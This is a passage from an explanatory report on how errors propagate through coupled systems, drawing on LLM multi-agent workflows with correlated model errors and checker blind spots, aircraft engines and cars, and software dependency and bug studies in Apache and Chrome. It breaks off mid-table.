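The researchers run the same task with and without a planted error. A language model compares the two versions of each agent's input and output, and scores the differences from 0 to 1 in four categories, such as factual errors and irrelevance. From many such pairs, the researchers estimate how strongly a change in an agent's input alters its output. If the planner multiplies a difference by 0.8 and the checker by 0.5, a difference of 0.5 in the planner's input should produce a difference of 0.2 in the checker's output (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5).

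REPA adds up the effects along paths of every length in a workflow as I + W + W² + ..., where W holds the measured strengths. The visibility matrix uses the same sum but reduces each entry to 1 or 0, while REPA keeps the numbers. Loops need no special condition because each round of a loop becomes a separate step.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows, including chains, debates and voting, with three Qwen models. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that went straight from the planted error to the final output. REPA was much better at ranking effects than at predicting their size. Its mean absolute error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly below the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. REPA can help a team decide which conditions to worry about most, but it doesn't give the probability that a referral will fail.

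The experiments also show why shared inputs matter. When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they gave the error to a single agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, because the other agents, which didn't have the error, could often compensate.

### Errors that models share

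Agents can also make the same mistake without receiving the same bad input, because their models have similar weaknesses. Mapping the connections between agents or planting an error will not detect this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher when models shared a developer or a base architecture.

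More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were also more likely to match those of other accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. The researchers also simulated using one model's answers to grade the others. The grader generally overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct when they made the same mistakes it did.

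Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one.

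Choosing models from different families, such as Qwen and Llama, can make their errors less correlated without much reducing how often both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged the same true and false claims. They took each judgment from a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

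Their explanation is a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is r, then:

Shared error = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. A more diverse pair has a lower r, but the total may not fall if one of the models is less accurate.

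### One planner and two possible checkers

Suppose the referral assistant's planner makes an error in 10% of referrals, and the hospital is choosing between two checkers. The first misses 20% of the planner's errors. The second tends to fail on the same cases as the planner and misses 60%.

| Per 1,000 referrals | Independent checker | Checker with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner's errors** | 100 | 100 |
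| **Errors the checker catches** | 80 | 40 |
| **Errors that reach a patient's record** | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) |
| **Propagation cost of the seven-component map** | 63.3% | 63.3% |

A checker that misses 60% of the errors lets through three times as many bad referrals as one that misses 20%, although the wiring and its score are the same. Adding a shared base model to the map wouldn't show which rate applies. If the two components use different models that happen to have similar weaknesses, there is no shared base model to add.

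Testing each checker alone might not help either. Suppose each would get 20% of the same referrals wrong when working alone. If a checker's errors are uncorrelated with the planner's, Gorbett and colleagues' formula gives a shared error of 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. With a correlation of one third, it gives 2% + ⅓ × 12% = 6%. Only testing them on the planner's own errors would distinguish the two checkers. A correlation of one third is realistic, since it lies between the two averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

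The formula can help the hospital decide what to improve. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, as switching families did in the study, would reduce bad referrals from 6.3% to 5.1%. Halving the checker's error rate to 10% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 4.2%.

The test has to use errors the planner makes naturally. Testers who invent errors tend to choose ones that look wrong to them, and a checker might catch nearly all of these while missing most of the errors it shares with the planner. A specialist would need to review about 1,000 of the planner's drafts to find 100 errors, then run each checker on those.

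Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no specialist. Both models assess a statement and its opposite, such as "this case is urgent" and "this case is not urgent". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. In the models' written answers, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It misses every case in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and those cases may be the most dangerous for a hospital.

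### Agents that read one another's answers

Communication can make agents less independent. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026) tested this with five GPT-4o agents with different personas, such as an activist and a traditionalist. In each of ten rounds, the agents assessed gender stereotypes about occupations by dividing 100% among five categories. Every third round, each agent received a message containing its own earlier assessment and the average of the others'.

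Liu measured how far each agent's assessment moved from its previous position, then divided this by the movement of agents working alone. A ratio below 1 means that agents moved less in the group than alone, which Liu interprets as the group's shared view holding them in place.

| Condition | Agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages from the others** | 5 | 0.803 |
| **No messages** | 5 | 0.978 |
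| **Irrelevant text of equal length** | 5 | 1.082 |
| **Messages from the others** | 3 | 1.143 |

Each condition had 30 runs. The 95% interval for the first ratio was 0.740 to 0.873, while the interval for agents without messages included 1. Irrelevant text didn't have the same effect, so a longer prompt alone wasn't the cause. The effect also disappeared in rounds without messages. In a smaller experiment with a new message every round, the agents' movement fell almost to zero by the tenth round.

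The ratio measures how much each agent changes, not how similar the agents are. Liu did find higher similarity between agents in a subset of the runs with messages, which supports the interpretation. But the messages also reminded each agent of its own earlier assessment, and that alone could have made it more consistent. Liu therefore calls the result an upper bound on the other agents' influence. The reversal with three agents has no confidence interval, and all the experiments used one type of task, so they give little basis for a rule about group size.

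A dependency map shows that agents exchange messages, but not whether those messages have made five agents' opinions less independent before a vote. A team can test for this by recording each agent's answer before and after it sees the others', then comparing the two. The hospital could test its checker the same way, by recording one verdict based only on the letter and the draft, and another after the checker has read the planner's reasoning.

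### How many trials an estimate needs

The number of trials needed depends on what the team wants to find out. These figures come from standard formulas with 95% confidence. The figure for comparing two checkers also uses an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Question | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| **Does a checker miss 20% of the planner's errors or 60%?** | About 23 errors per checker, from about 230 referrals |
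| **What is a miss rate near 20%, to within 5 points?** | About 250 errors, from about 2,500 referrals |
| **Is a passing rate below 1%?** | About 300 trials without a single adoption |
| **Is a passing rate below 0.1%?** | About 3,000 trials without a single adoption |

An experiment needs few trials to detect a large difference but many to detect a rare event. This is a problem for safety because a hospital may care most about an error that reaches a patient once in several thousand referrals. Results from small experiments can also look more certain than they are. If an error passes in 20 trials out of 20, the true rate could still be as low as 84%.

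For REPA, Yu and colleagues chose 100 measurements per agent. Their estimates varied only about a fifth as much with 100 measurements as with five, and another 50 narrowed the range only slightly. At 100 pairs of runs per link, the referral assistant's eight links would take 1,600 runs. The trials also need to cover different tasks, because running one letter 100 times shows how consistently the assistant handles that letter but very little about how it handles others.

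Even a precise estimate applies only to the tasks and versions the team tested. REPA's rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. In Liu's experiment with messages, the ratio was 0.803 for GPT-4o but 0.391 for Qwen3.7-Plus. The code around the model also affects the results. In Gurram's study, Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with one interface and 93.5% with another, which changes how often a planted error can spread. If the hospital replaces the planner's model, the map may stay the same, but the team will have to measure the passing rates and the checker's miss rate again.

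## Evidence from aircraft engines and cars

Researchers have compared dependency maps of an aircraft engine, a helicopter and many cars with problems in designing them. Each study measured a different outcome, such as conversations engineers failed to have, warranty repairs or the spread of design changes. None shows that a high coupling score predicts an unsafe failure, though one comes fairly close to a real test of prediction.

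### Missed conversations at Pratt & Whitney

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) studies the PW4098, a large commercial aircraft engine made by Pratt & Whitney. It examines whether teams talked to each other when their components depended on each other.

Design experts divided the engine into eight systems and 54 components. A component depended on another if the second limited its shape or passed it forces, material, energy or signals. For each pair of components, the experts rated these five types of dependency from −2 (harmful) to +2 (required). The researchers added up each pair's ratings, ignoring minus signs, and called the interface weak if the total was four or less and strong if it was higher.

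Each component had its own design team, so the researchers could ask each team which other teams it went to for technical information and compare the answers with the first matrix. They left out six teams responsible for making the whole engine work, because those teams talked to almost everyone.

| | Teams communicated | Teams did not communicate |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong interface** | 180 | 70 |
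| **Weak interface** | 169 | 150 |
| **No known interface** | 74 | 2,219 |

The two matrices agree in 90% of cells, but most cells are blank, so they would have agreed in 80% even if no team had ever spoken to another. The communication rates are more informative. Teams communicated across 61% of the known interfaces, but in only 3% of the cases with no known interface. The other 220 of the 569 known interfaces (39%) had no matching communication.

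Teams missed 47% of weak interfaces and 28% of strong ones. They also missed 52% of the interfaces between different systems, such as the fan and the low-pressure turbine. For those interfaces, Sosa and colleagues found no significant evidence that teams were more likely to attend to strong ones than weak ones. Engineers later said they had mistaken many of the strong ones for weak.

This study measured missed coordination, not engine failure. Teams in the same group often got the information through a third team, so some of the 220 interfaces may not have been neglected.

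Two of the missed strong interfaces caused major setbacks. One led to excessive loads in early tests, which damaged hardware and forced the company to redesign components and rebuild test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component and was discovered only after the first engines had entered service, when it cost much more to fix. But Sosa and colleagues don't report how many problems arose at interfaces where the teams did communicate, so we can't tell from these two cases how much a lack of communication raises the risk.

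The survey also revealed real dependencies that the experts had not identified. Of the 74 conversations without a known interface, 25 were between people working on different systems that the researchers had classed as modular, and many of these 25 concerned such dependencies.

### Warranty repairs and the inverted U

*The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2010) used an outcome that matters more to customers, warranty repairs. It compared the structure of a large car maker's vehicles with the repairs on each subsystem, such as the front suspension or the steering wheel.

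The map of links between subsystems was built from engineering change orders, the forms designers file when they release or alter a part. A form for a new part lists the other parts it touches or works with, so the link between two subsystems grew stronger each time their parts appeared on the same form. A subsystem's centrality was the total strength of its links, scaled to allow comparison. This measure ignores indirect paths, so it is closer to a count of direct links than to propagation cost.

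The change orders also had to serve as the record of communication. Wallace Hopp told Reliable Plant, a trade publication, that the design work had begun as much as five years earlier, too long ago for engineers to remember whom they had talked to. The company rejected a search of emails and phone records as too intrusive. The researchers instead used the change orders to see which engineers had dealt with one another, a method that would have missed informal conversations. They defined a "coordination deficit" as the amount by which the links between subsystems exceeded the communication between their engineers.

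Warranty claims rose with a subsystem's centrality up to a point and then fell. When the researchers split the 2005 subsystems into ten groups by centrality, claims rose with centrality within each of the seven lower groups and fell within each of the top three.

The fitted curve for 2005 adds 3.78x − 6.07x² to a subsystem's expected warranty incidents, where x is its centrality. It peaks at x = 3.78 / (2 × 6.07) = 0.311.

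| Centrality | Added incidents |
|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.32 |
| **0.311** | 0.59 |
| **0.5** | 0.37 |

The average subsystem had about 4.1 incidents, so the hump is only about 5 to 7% of the average. Even that figure is uncertain, because the summary statistics for 2006 list a maximum of 0.498 for centrality and 0.739 for its square, which should be about 0.25. The comparison of ten groups doesn't depend on the squared term, so it is better evidence for the curve's shape than the formula is for its height.

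The coordination deficit had a similarly modest effect. In the 2006 data, a subsystem whose deficit was one standard deviation above average had about 0.17 more warranty incidents, or 3.7% of the mean. Centrality and the deficit were fairly strongly correlated (0.52), but the 2010 study put them in separate models, so it can't show how much of the deficit's apparent effect came from poor communication rather than the subsystem's position.

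Both measures of the car's structure explained some variation in repairs that a demanding baseline did not, though the baseline accounted for most of what the models explained. The baseline included the previous year's warranty record, the numbers of parts, engineers and change orders, the share of new parts, and two measures of trouble during design. It explained 64.2% of the variation in 2006 repairs. Adding centrality and its square raised this to 66.9%, and adding the deficit instead raised it to 69.5%. These figures are adjusted for the extra variables.

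The researchers repeated the 2005 analysis on 2006 cars and found the same pattern. They estimated new coefficients for 2006, and the curve's peak moved from 0.311 to about 0.36. A stricter test would have used the 2005 coefficients unchanged to predict the 2006 repairs.

### Why the most central parts did better

*In-house Globalization* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2011), by the same researchers, offers an explanation. Engineers make more mistakes in central subsystems, but the company also devotes more resources to them and catches the mistakes before the cars are sold. Moderately central subsystems are still complicated enough to go wrong, but they get less attention.

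The first part of this claim has good support. The 2011 paper examined four vehicle programmes, each with 243 subsystems, and calculated the share of each subsystem's change orders that recorded a design error, which averaged 34.5%. An increase of one standard deviation in centrality raised that share by 8.1%, to about 37.3%. The paper fitted only a straight line, so it could not have detected the inverted U.

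Spreading the work over more countries also raised the error rate, by 9.8% for each standard deviation. The increase was concentrated in central subsystems. Subsystems with few links had slightly fewer errors when their work was spread more widely, perhaps because the company could send the work to whichever office did it best.

The evidence for extra attention is weaker. The correlation between centrality and the number of engineers was 0.09 in the 2006 warranty data and −0.03 in the 2011 study, which suggests that central subsystems did not have many more engineers. The company may have given them more testing, more senior staff or more of its managers' time, none of which would appear in a head count. Faults in central subsystems may also be less likely to result in a warranty claim, for reasons unrelated to attention.

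Hopp also told Reliable Plant that inadequate communication accounted for roughly 20% of design problems. Managers in the industry had estimated that 40% of quality problems come from design, so inadequate communication would account for about 8% of all quality problems. Both estimates are rough, and the 20% figure is valid only if the correlation behind it is causal.

### Predicting how changes spread through a helicopter

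A map can also help designers predict the work that a change will create. *Predicting Change Propagation in Complex Design* (Clarkson, Simons and Eckert, 2004) describes a method for this, developed with Westland Helicopters, which partly redesigned its EH101 for each new customer. The effects of a change are hard to isolate in a helicopter because almost everything affects its weight, balance or vibration.

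Experienced designers estimate two numbers for each direct link between components: the likelihood that a change to one will force a change to the other, and the impact, which is the share of the second component's design work that would have to be redone. Multiplying them gives the risk. The method then also includes changes that spread indirectly through other components.

Suppose a customer wants different weapons, and the designers want to know the risk to the fuselage. These numbers are invented.

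| Route | Likelihood | Impact on the fuselage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons → fuselage** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| **Weapons → wiring → fuselage** | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The combined risk is 1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.06) = 0.20, a third higher than the risk from the direct link alone. The formula holds only if the two routes are independent, which they may not be. For example, a heavier weapon could make both more likely.

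Unlike propagation cost, this method distinguishes links that almost always carry a change from those that rarely do. It also requires many more expert judgments, and Keller, Eckert and Clarkson (2006), in *Heuristics for Change Prediction*, question their reliability because experts are poor at estimating likelihoods. The calculation can also become very large. A diesel engine with 41 components and 254 links has an expected 8.5 × 10¹⁹ routes, although limiting routes to six steps reduces the number to a manageable 1.9 million.

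Keller and colleagues therefore tested whether the pattern of links in the map could replace the full calculation. They tried three simple measures for each pair of components: the length of the shortest route between them, the smallest number of links whose removal would separate them, and the number of neighbours they share. The table shows how much of the variation in the method's own likelihoods each measure explained.

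| Product | Components | Shortest route | Links to cut | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diesel engine** | 41 | 33% | 45% | 38% |
| **Jet engine** | 32 | 27% | 44% | 40% |
| **Helicopter** | 19 | 11% | 9% | 2% |

The measures worked passably for the two engines but badly for the helicopter, where most direct likelihoods were tiny and a few were very large. An unweighted map of such a product omits most of what designers need to know. However, both sets of numbers in the comparison were calculated rather than recorded from real changes.

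There is little evidence about real changes. Keller and colleagues say the full method's predictions for the diesel engine "clearly matched" designers' expectations and records of past changes, but they give no hit rate or number of false alarms. Matching designers' expectations is also a weak test when designers supplied the likelihoods.

Clarkson and colleagues' summary of their helicopter study describes a mathematical model and a prototype tool but gives no figure for how well the predictions matched recorded changes. Cambridge Advanced Modeller's *Change prediction for an EH101 helicopter*, an account from the university where the method originated, says that interviews, group sessions and specific redesign examples led to the method. Those examples could illustrate the method but would not independently test it. The same group's tutorial, *Using CPM for risk prediction*, says that few,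 if any, tools of this kind have been evaluated quantitatively.

### What 41,500 change requests add

Giffin and colleagues (2009) used records instead of estimates in *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems*. They analysed 41,500 change requests from the eight-year design of a complex sensor system and traced which requests had led to others or shared a parent. They then assigned the requests to 46 areas of the system and looked for recurring patterns among one, two or three connected changes.

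Researchers could use records like these to test change prediction properly. They would need a map from the start of the project, with a likelihood for each link, and could then count how often a change in one area led to a change in another. Eight years of requests would supply enough cases to check whether links rated at 30% carried changes about 30% of the time.

The records would still need careful handling, because only 48.2% of the proposed changes went ahead. If managers tended to reject the changes likely to affect the most components, the completed changes would understate coupling in the most tightly coupled areas. A test that counted only completed changes could then give an accurate map a low score.

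Links between components can also become more dangerous without any change to the map of those links. *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products*, based on case studies at an aerospace company and an automotive company, found that changes tend to spread when there isn't enough margin between coupled components. If a pump is made heavier, for instance, its bracket has to change too unless the bracket has strength to spare. Other causes the study identified were encroachment on design constraints and weaknesses in the companies' tools and processes. To predict whether a change will spread, a designer therefore needs to know how much margin remains, which an ordinary design structure matrix doesn't include.

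### Do products resemble the organizations that make them?

The engine and car studies both compare a product's structure with that of the group that designs it. The mirroring hypothesis holds that the two should be similar. Leo (2019), in *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization*, explains why the hypothesis appeals to managers: if a product divides neatly into modules, its makers should need less explicit coordination, because the agreed interfaces replace some of it.

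The Pratt & Whitney data support the basic resemblance between which teams communicate and which components connect. Teams were about 19 times as likely to communicate when their components had a known interface as when they had none. But the company had arranged its teams to match the engine, with one team per component and one group per system, so some resemblance was inevitable. Sosa and colleagues also acknowledge that the influence could run both ways, with conversations between teams creating some of the interfaces.

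The 39% of interfaces without matching communication are evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis. So is the finding that unmatched interfaces were more common between modular systems than where one system ran through the whole engine. Modularity may have encouraged teams to stop talking even where a dependency remained. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for indirect interfaces, so it is suggestive at most.

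The warranty data suggest that companies should at least avoid too little communication, since larger coordination deficits went with more repairs. Matching communication too closely to the documented interfaces could also do harm. At Pratt & Whitney, two teams followed the company's requirements document, saw no need to meet, and missed loads between their components that the document omitted. Other teams found unknown interfaces because they talked even where no interface was documented.

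Leo proposes a contingent model, in which the strength of the relationship depends on circumstances. This model fits this evidence better than a universal rule does. Software researchers have also tested the relationship by comparing the structure of programs with the teams that write them.

### What the researchers knew in advance

These studies differ a good deal in how close they came to predicting an outcome in advance.

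| Study | Outcome | Was it a prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| **Sosa and colleagues** | Missed communication | No. The researchers linked the two costly setbacks to missed interfaces afterwards |
| **Gokpinar and colleagues, 2010** | Warranty repairs | Partly. The design records came first, but the researchers fitted their models to known repairs |
| **Clarkson and colleagues** | Spread of design changes | In principle. The method produces forecasts, but the reported match is with past changes to another product |
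| **Giffin and colleagues** | Connected change requests | No. The study describes changes that had already occurred |

The warranty study is the most encouraging of the four for using a map as an early warning, because the car maker could have calculated every subsystem's centrality and coordination deficit before selling any cars. But it would have needed repair data to find where the curve peaked.

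Pratt & Whitney acted on its map by giving teams explicit responsibility for critical interfaces on the next engine, including the two behind the earlier setbacks. Comparing problems at those interfaces with problems elsewhere on the new engine would have been a good test, but Sosa and colleagues' study ended before that comparison was possible.

The attention a company gives to particular subsystems creates a further difficulty, even for a perfectly timed prediction. In a hypothetical case, a company knows that one subsystem is central and checks it heavily.

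| | Central subsystem | Middling subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| **Design errors** | 100 | 60 |
| **Errors caught before sale** | 90 | 30 |
| **Errors that reach customers** | 10 | 30 |

The central subsystem appears three times as reliable as the other when judged by warranty claims, which makes a coupling score that ranked it as the greater risk look wrong. A manager who believed the claims might move some inspectors away from it. If inspectors then caught 50% of the subsystem's 100 errors instead of 90%, 50 errors would reach customers instead of 10.

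Old parts may have the opposite problem. *Carryover Parts and New Product Reliability* (Dogan, 2009) found that parts reused from earlier models were a major source of quality problems at a vehicle manufacturer, and that their failure rate grew with each generation. Engineers may check a familiar part less, even though the parts around it have changed. Reuse is evidently not always worse, since the warranty study found that subsystems with more new parts had more repairs. But a part's good record in one model does not justify skipping checks in the next.

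To separate the effects of coupling from those of attention, researchers would have to record the errors caught before release, the errors that escaped, and the amount of checking each component received. The car maker's change orders and warranty claims supplied data on both kinds of error, but not on the amount of checking. Without that, nobody can tell whether its most central subsystems were less prone to errors or just checked more closely.

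## Evidence from software

Software gives researchers far larger samples than engines or cars do. They can extract dependencies from source code automatically, and developers usually record which files they changed to fix each bug. Software is also the closest of these fields to compound AI systems, which consist partly of ordinary code. The best evidence so far is that components in cyclic groups have more bugs than others. It is less clear whether developers can learn much from a coupling score that they couldn't learn from a file's length and history.

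### Cycles in 17 Apache applications

*Linking Cyclicality and Product Quality* (Sosa, Mihm and Browning, 2013) examines 17 open-source Java applications from the Apache Software Foundation. Sosa had earlier led the study of Pratt & Whitney's engine. The researchers followed 7,103 components, each a Java class and usually a single source file, through 111 releases, for a total of 28,394 observations. For every release, they extracted a dependency map from the code and counted the bugs that developers traced to each component.

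They wanted to separate the effect of visibility fan-out, measured here as the share of all other components that a component depends on directly or indirectly, from that of membership in a cyclic group. The two overlap because each member of a cyclic group depends, at least indirectly, on every other member.

There are good reasons to expect more bugs in cycles. In a one-way chain, developers can finish the first component before they start on the next, but a cycle has no natural starting point. If developers revise its components one at a time, each revision may force another, and if they revise them all together, they have a lot to keep in mind at once. Release 1.4 of Ant, a tool for building programs, had 160 components and three cyclic groups of 6, 11 and 18 components.

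The statistical model held constant each component's length, internal complexity, age, number of changes and number of past contributors, along with features of the whole application.

| Comparison | Difference in bugs |
|---|---|
| **Member of a cyclic group, against a non-member** | 58% more |
| **Visibility fan-out higher by one standard deviation (about 22 percentage points)** | 35% more |
| **Higher visibility fan-in** | No clear difference |

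A component tended to have more bugs if it relied on many others, but not if many others relied on it (high fan-in). Earlier studies had also found no consistent effect of fan-in.

As a further check, Sosa and colleagues compared components in cyclic groups with components outside them that had similar fan-in and fan-out. In this matched sample of 6,064 components, those in cyclic groups averaged 0.318 bugs per release, 80% more than the average of 0.177 for the others. The difference is roughly one extra bug per release for every seven components in a cyclic group.

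Users and developers reported the bugs after each release, so the bugs are unlikely to have caused the structure. But the researchers fitted their model to the same bugs it explains, and they didn't use it to forecast bugs in a later release. The number of past changes to a component, a simpler measure, also correlated much more strongly with bugs (0.45) than membership in a cyclic group (0.14) or visibility fan-out (0.11) did. A team that only wants a list of files to check could reasonably start with the change history.

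### Central components and module boundaries

Visibility scores can't show which members of a cyclic group are most likely to have bugs, so Sosa and colleagues counted how many other members each one was directly linked to. They also counted how many modules the group was spread across, using the folders in which developers had organized the code.

| Change, with the others held constant | Additional bugs per component |
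|---|---|
| **One more component in the cyclic group** | 0.9% |
| **One more member with a direct link to this component** | 1.7% |
| **One more module boundary crossed by the group** | 2.7% |

These small percentages compound, so a component in a group of 30 would have about 20% more bugs than one in a group of 10, even if both had the same direct links and module boundaries.

The effect of module boundaries resembles the pattern at Pratt & Whitney, where teams missed interfaces between systems more often than those within a system. Developers working on one module may not know that their code is part of a loop through several others. In the Apache applications, 87% of cyclic groups crossed at least one module boundary.

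Sosa and colleagues advise managers to break cycles where they can, and otherwise to shrink them or keep each one inside a single module. This is sensible advice, but the study compared existing components and didn't test whether breaking a cycle removes bugs. A redesign can also introduce new bugs.

### Why more hubs can mean fewer bugs

A hub is a component with an unusually large number of direct links. Some hubs are services that many components use, such as memory-management code. Others, such as a user interface, use many components themselves. If every link added risk, a program with more hubs should have more bugs.

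In *Degree Distribution and Quality in Complex Engineered Systems*, Sosa, Mihm and Browning (2011) examined 105 releases of 16 Apache products and found that releases with a larger share of hubs had fewer bugs, up to a point. They tried several definitions of a hub. Under one, a hub was any component used directly by at least 15% of the others, and a release whose share of hubs was one standard deviation higher had 67% fewer bugs, other things being equal.

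The relation was curved. In the fitted model, bugs were lowest when hubs made up 9.0% of the components, compared with an average share of 2.3%. The researchers suggest that a hub lets developers route many requests through one well-checked place instead of maintaining many separate connections, but that too many hubs become hard to coordinate.

The 9.0% figure is weakly supported as a target. It is more than two standard deviations above the average, and no release had a share above 13.5%, so the rising side of the curve is based on very few releases. The model also had 18 other variables, plus separate terms for each product and year, which is a lot to estimate from 105 releases.

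The hub study counted bugs in whole releases, while the later cycle study counted them in individual components, so both findings can be true. A user interface that relies on half the program, for example, may have many bugs of its own and still make the rest of the program simpler.

The difference between components and whole systems matters even more for propagation cost. Both studies included it as a control variable, and its correlation with the number of bugs was 0.00 in each. With the other variables held constant, a higher propagation cost generally went with fewer bugs. These results count as one finding because both studies started from the same 69 Apache projects, and neither study set out to test propagation cost. Still, a measure that helps rank components within a program may not show which of two programs is more reliable.

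### From bugs to vulnerabilities in Chrome

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Many vulnerabilities never lead to harm, but they are closer to unsafe failures than ordinary bugs are. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture Coupling and Software Vulnerabilities*, Lagerström, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) looked for a link between coupling and vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser. They mapped the March 2016 version and analysed 16,268 of its files, 290 of which developers had changed to fix 185 vulnerabilities.

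The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with whether a file was one of the 290, and with its length. The researchers took logarithms of everything except core membership, which is yes or no.

| Measure | Correlation with vulnerability | Correlation with lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| **Lines changed to fix ordinary bugs** | 0.180 | 0.801 |
| **Direct fan-out** | 0.140 | 0.707 |
| **Lines of code** | 0.135 | – |
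| **Direct fan-in** | 0.084 | 0.203 |
| **Core membership** | 0.066 | 0.202 |
| **Visibility fan-in** | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| **Visibility fan-out** | 0.026 | 0.384 |

All the correlations with vulnerability are statistically significant, but with 16,268 files even a very weak one would be. The strongest correlation is with past bug fixing, which isn't a measure of coupling.

Chrome's core, its largest cyclic group, held 44% of the files but almost 70% of the vulnerable ones. About 2.8% of core files were vulnerable, compared with 1.0% of the rest. Part of this difference reflects how much developers had worked on the files. When Lagerström and colleagues controlled for past bug fixing and the amount of commenting, the odds of a vulnerability were about 1.8 times as high in the core as outside it, down from about three times without those controls.

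The researchers couldn't tell which kind of coupling mattered. Core membership and visibility fan-in were almost the same measure in this program, with a correlation of 0.93. The researchers tried five models with different coupling measures, and each explained about 20% of the variation by one common statistic. They also had to leave lines of code out of these models because that measure was too closely correlated with past bug fixing.

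The sample also has gaps. Only 185 of the 1,063 published vulnerabilities in Chrome's bug tracker remained in the analysis. The researchers couldn't link most of the others to changes in Chrome's own code, often because the flaw was in an outside project. They excluded another 94 because these were in a large directory that Chrome had recently absorbed. The list of vulnerabilities also goes back years before the 2016 map. Using a map from 2010 gave similar results, but neither analysis forecast vulnerabilities that nobody had found yet.

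### Earlier studies and the test of a new release

Other researchers have found coupling more useful for predicting ordinary defects than vulnerabilities. Lagerström and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Zimmermann and Nagappan, *Predicting Defects Using Network Analysis on Dependency Graphs*, which found that network measures such as density and centrality predicted defects better than other complexity metrics. But Zimmermann and other colleagues found only weak correlations between a set of software metrics and vulnerabilities in Windows Vista.

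The review also found conflicting evidence on whether code metrics predict vulnerabilities. Chowdhury and Zulkernine used complexity, coupling and related measures to identify most of the vulnerable files in Firefox, with a tolerable number of false alarms. Morrison and colleagues found no significant relation between complexity and vulnerabilities in Microsoft products.

How researchers test such a model can matter as much as which measures it includes. If they fit it to two thirds of the files in a release and test it on the remaining third, the model already reflects which kinds of file caused trouble in that release, perhaps because of one rushed feature. A development team doesn't have that information when it decides what to check. Neither the Apache studies nor the Chrome study tested a model on a later release.

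### Is coupling just another name for size?

El Emam and colleagues objected in 2001 that a coupling score may only reflect file length, since longer files tend to have both more links and more bugs. Coupling scores for agent runs may likewise only reflect the length of the run.

This objection is much stronger against some scores than others. In Chrome, direct fan-out correlated at 0.71 with lines of code, so it may add little to a line count. The correlation was only 0.20 for core membership in Chrome and 0.25 for membership in a cyclic group in the Apache applications. This makes sense, because a long file can easily call many others, but whether those calls complete a loop depends on what the other files do.

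Researchers can answer the objection more directly by comparing files of the same length. The Apache study of cycles did this statistically, and so did Sturtevant (2013), in *Technical Debt in Large Systems*. Sturtevant used 94,364 observations of files from eight releases of one company's software, and measured how many lines developers changed in each file to fix bugs. The model controlled for each file's length, age and internal complexity, and for the amount of other work on it.

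| Type of file | Lines changed to fix bugs, relative to peripheral files |
|---|---|
| **Peripheral** | 1.0 |
| **Shared** | 1.4 |
| **Control** | 2.3 |
| **Core** | 3.1 |

In this model, being in the core had the same effect as an extra 1,100 lines of code, which is twice the length of an average file. The outcome was the number of lines changed to fix bugs, so core files may have had more bugs, or each bug may have taken more lines to fix.

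The control for size is also imperfect. The model assumes that every extra line multiplies the expected amount of bug fixing by the same factor. An extra 1,000 lines would multiply it by 2.8, which is believable, but an extra 5,000 would multiply it by about 180. If length actually affects bug fixing in a different way, some of its effect could show up in the model as an effect of coupling. The main model in the Apache study makes the same kind of assumption.

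Controlling for file length may hide some of the harm that coupling does. Suppose a file gets data from ten others and needs separate code to convert each format. The conversion code makes the file longer and will contain some of its bugs. In a comparison with equally long files, those bugs would count toward the effect of length, even though coupling caused them.

Lagerström and colleagues reviewed older studies with conflicting results. One team found that lines of code indicated defects better than coupling did, and another found that coupling was a better indicator than traditional measures such as lines of code.

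The evidence is therefore strongest for cyclic groups, whose members had more bugs, or needed more bug fixing, in both studies that controlled for length. For direct fan-out in Chrome, the effects of size and coupling have not been separated. A more practical test would be to forecast bugs in a new release from length and past changes alone, then add a coupling score and see whether the forecast improves. That would show whether the score is worth calculating, even if it remained unclear how much of its effect was due to size.

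### What a base rate of 1.8% does to a warning

Even a score that adds information can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Only 290 of the 16,268 Chrome files, or 1.8%, had a known vulnerability. Suppose a new coupling score flags a tenth of the files and catches half the vulnerable ones. The table compares this invented score with flagging every file in Chrome's core.

| | Invented score | Core membership |
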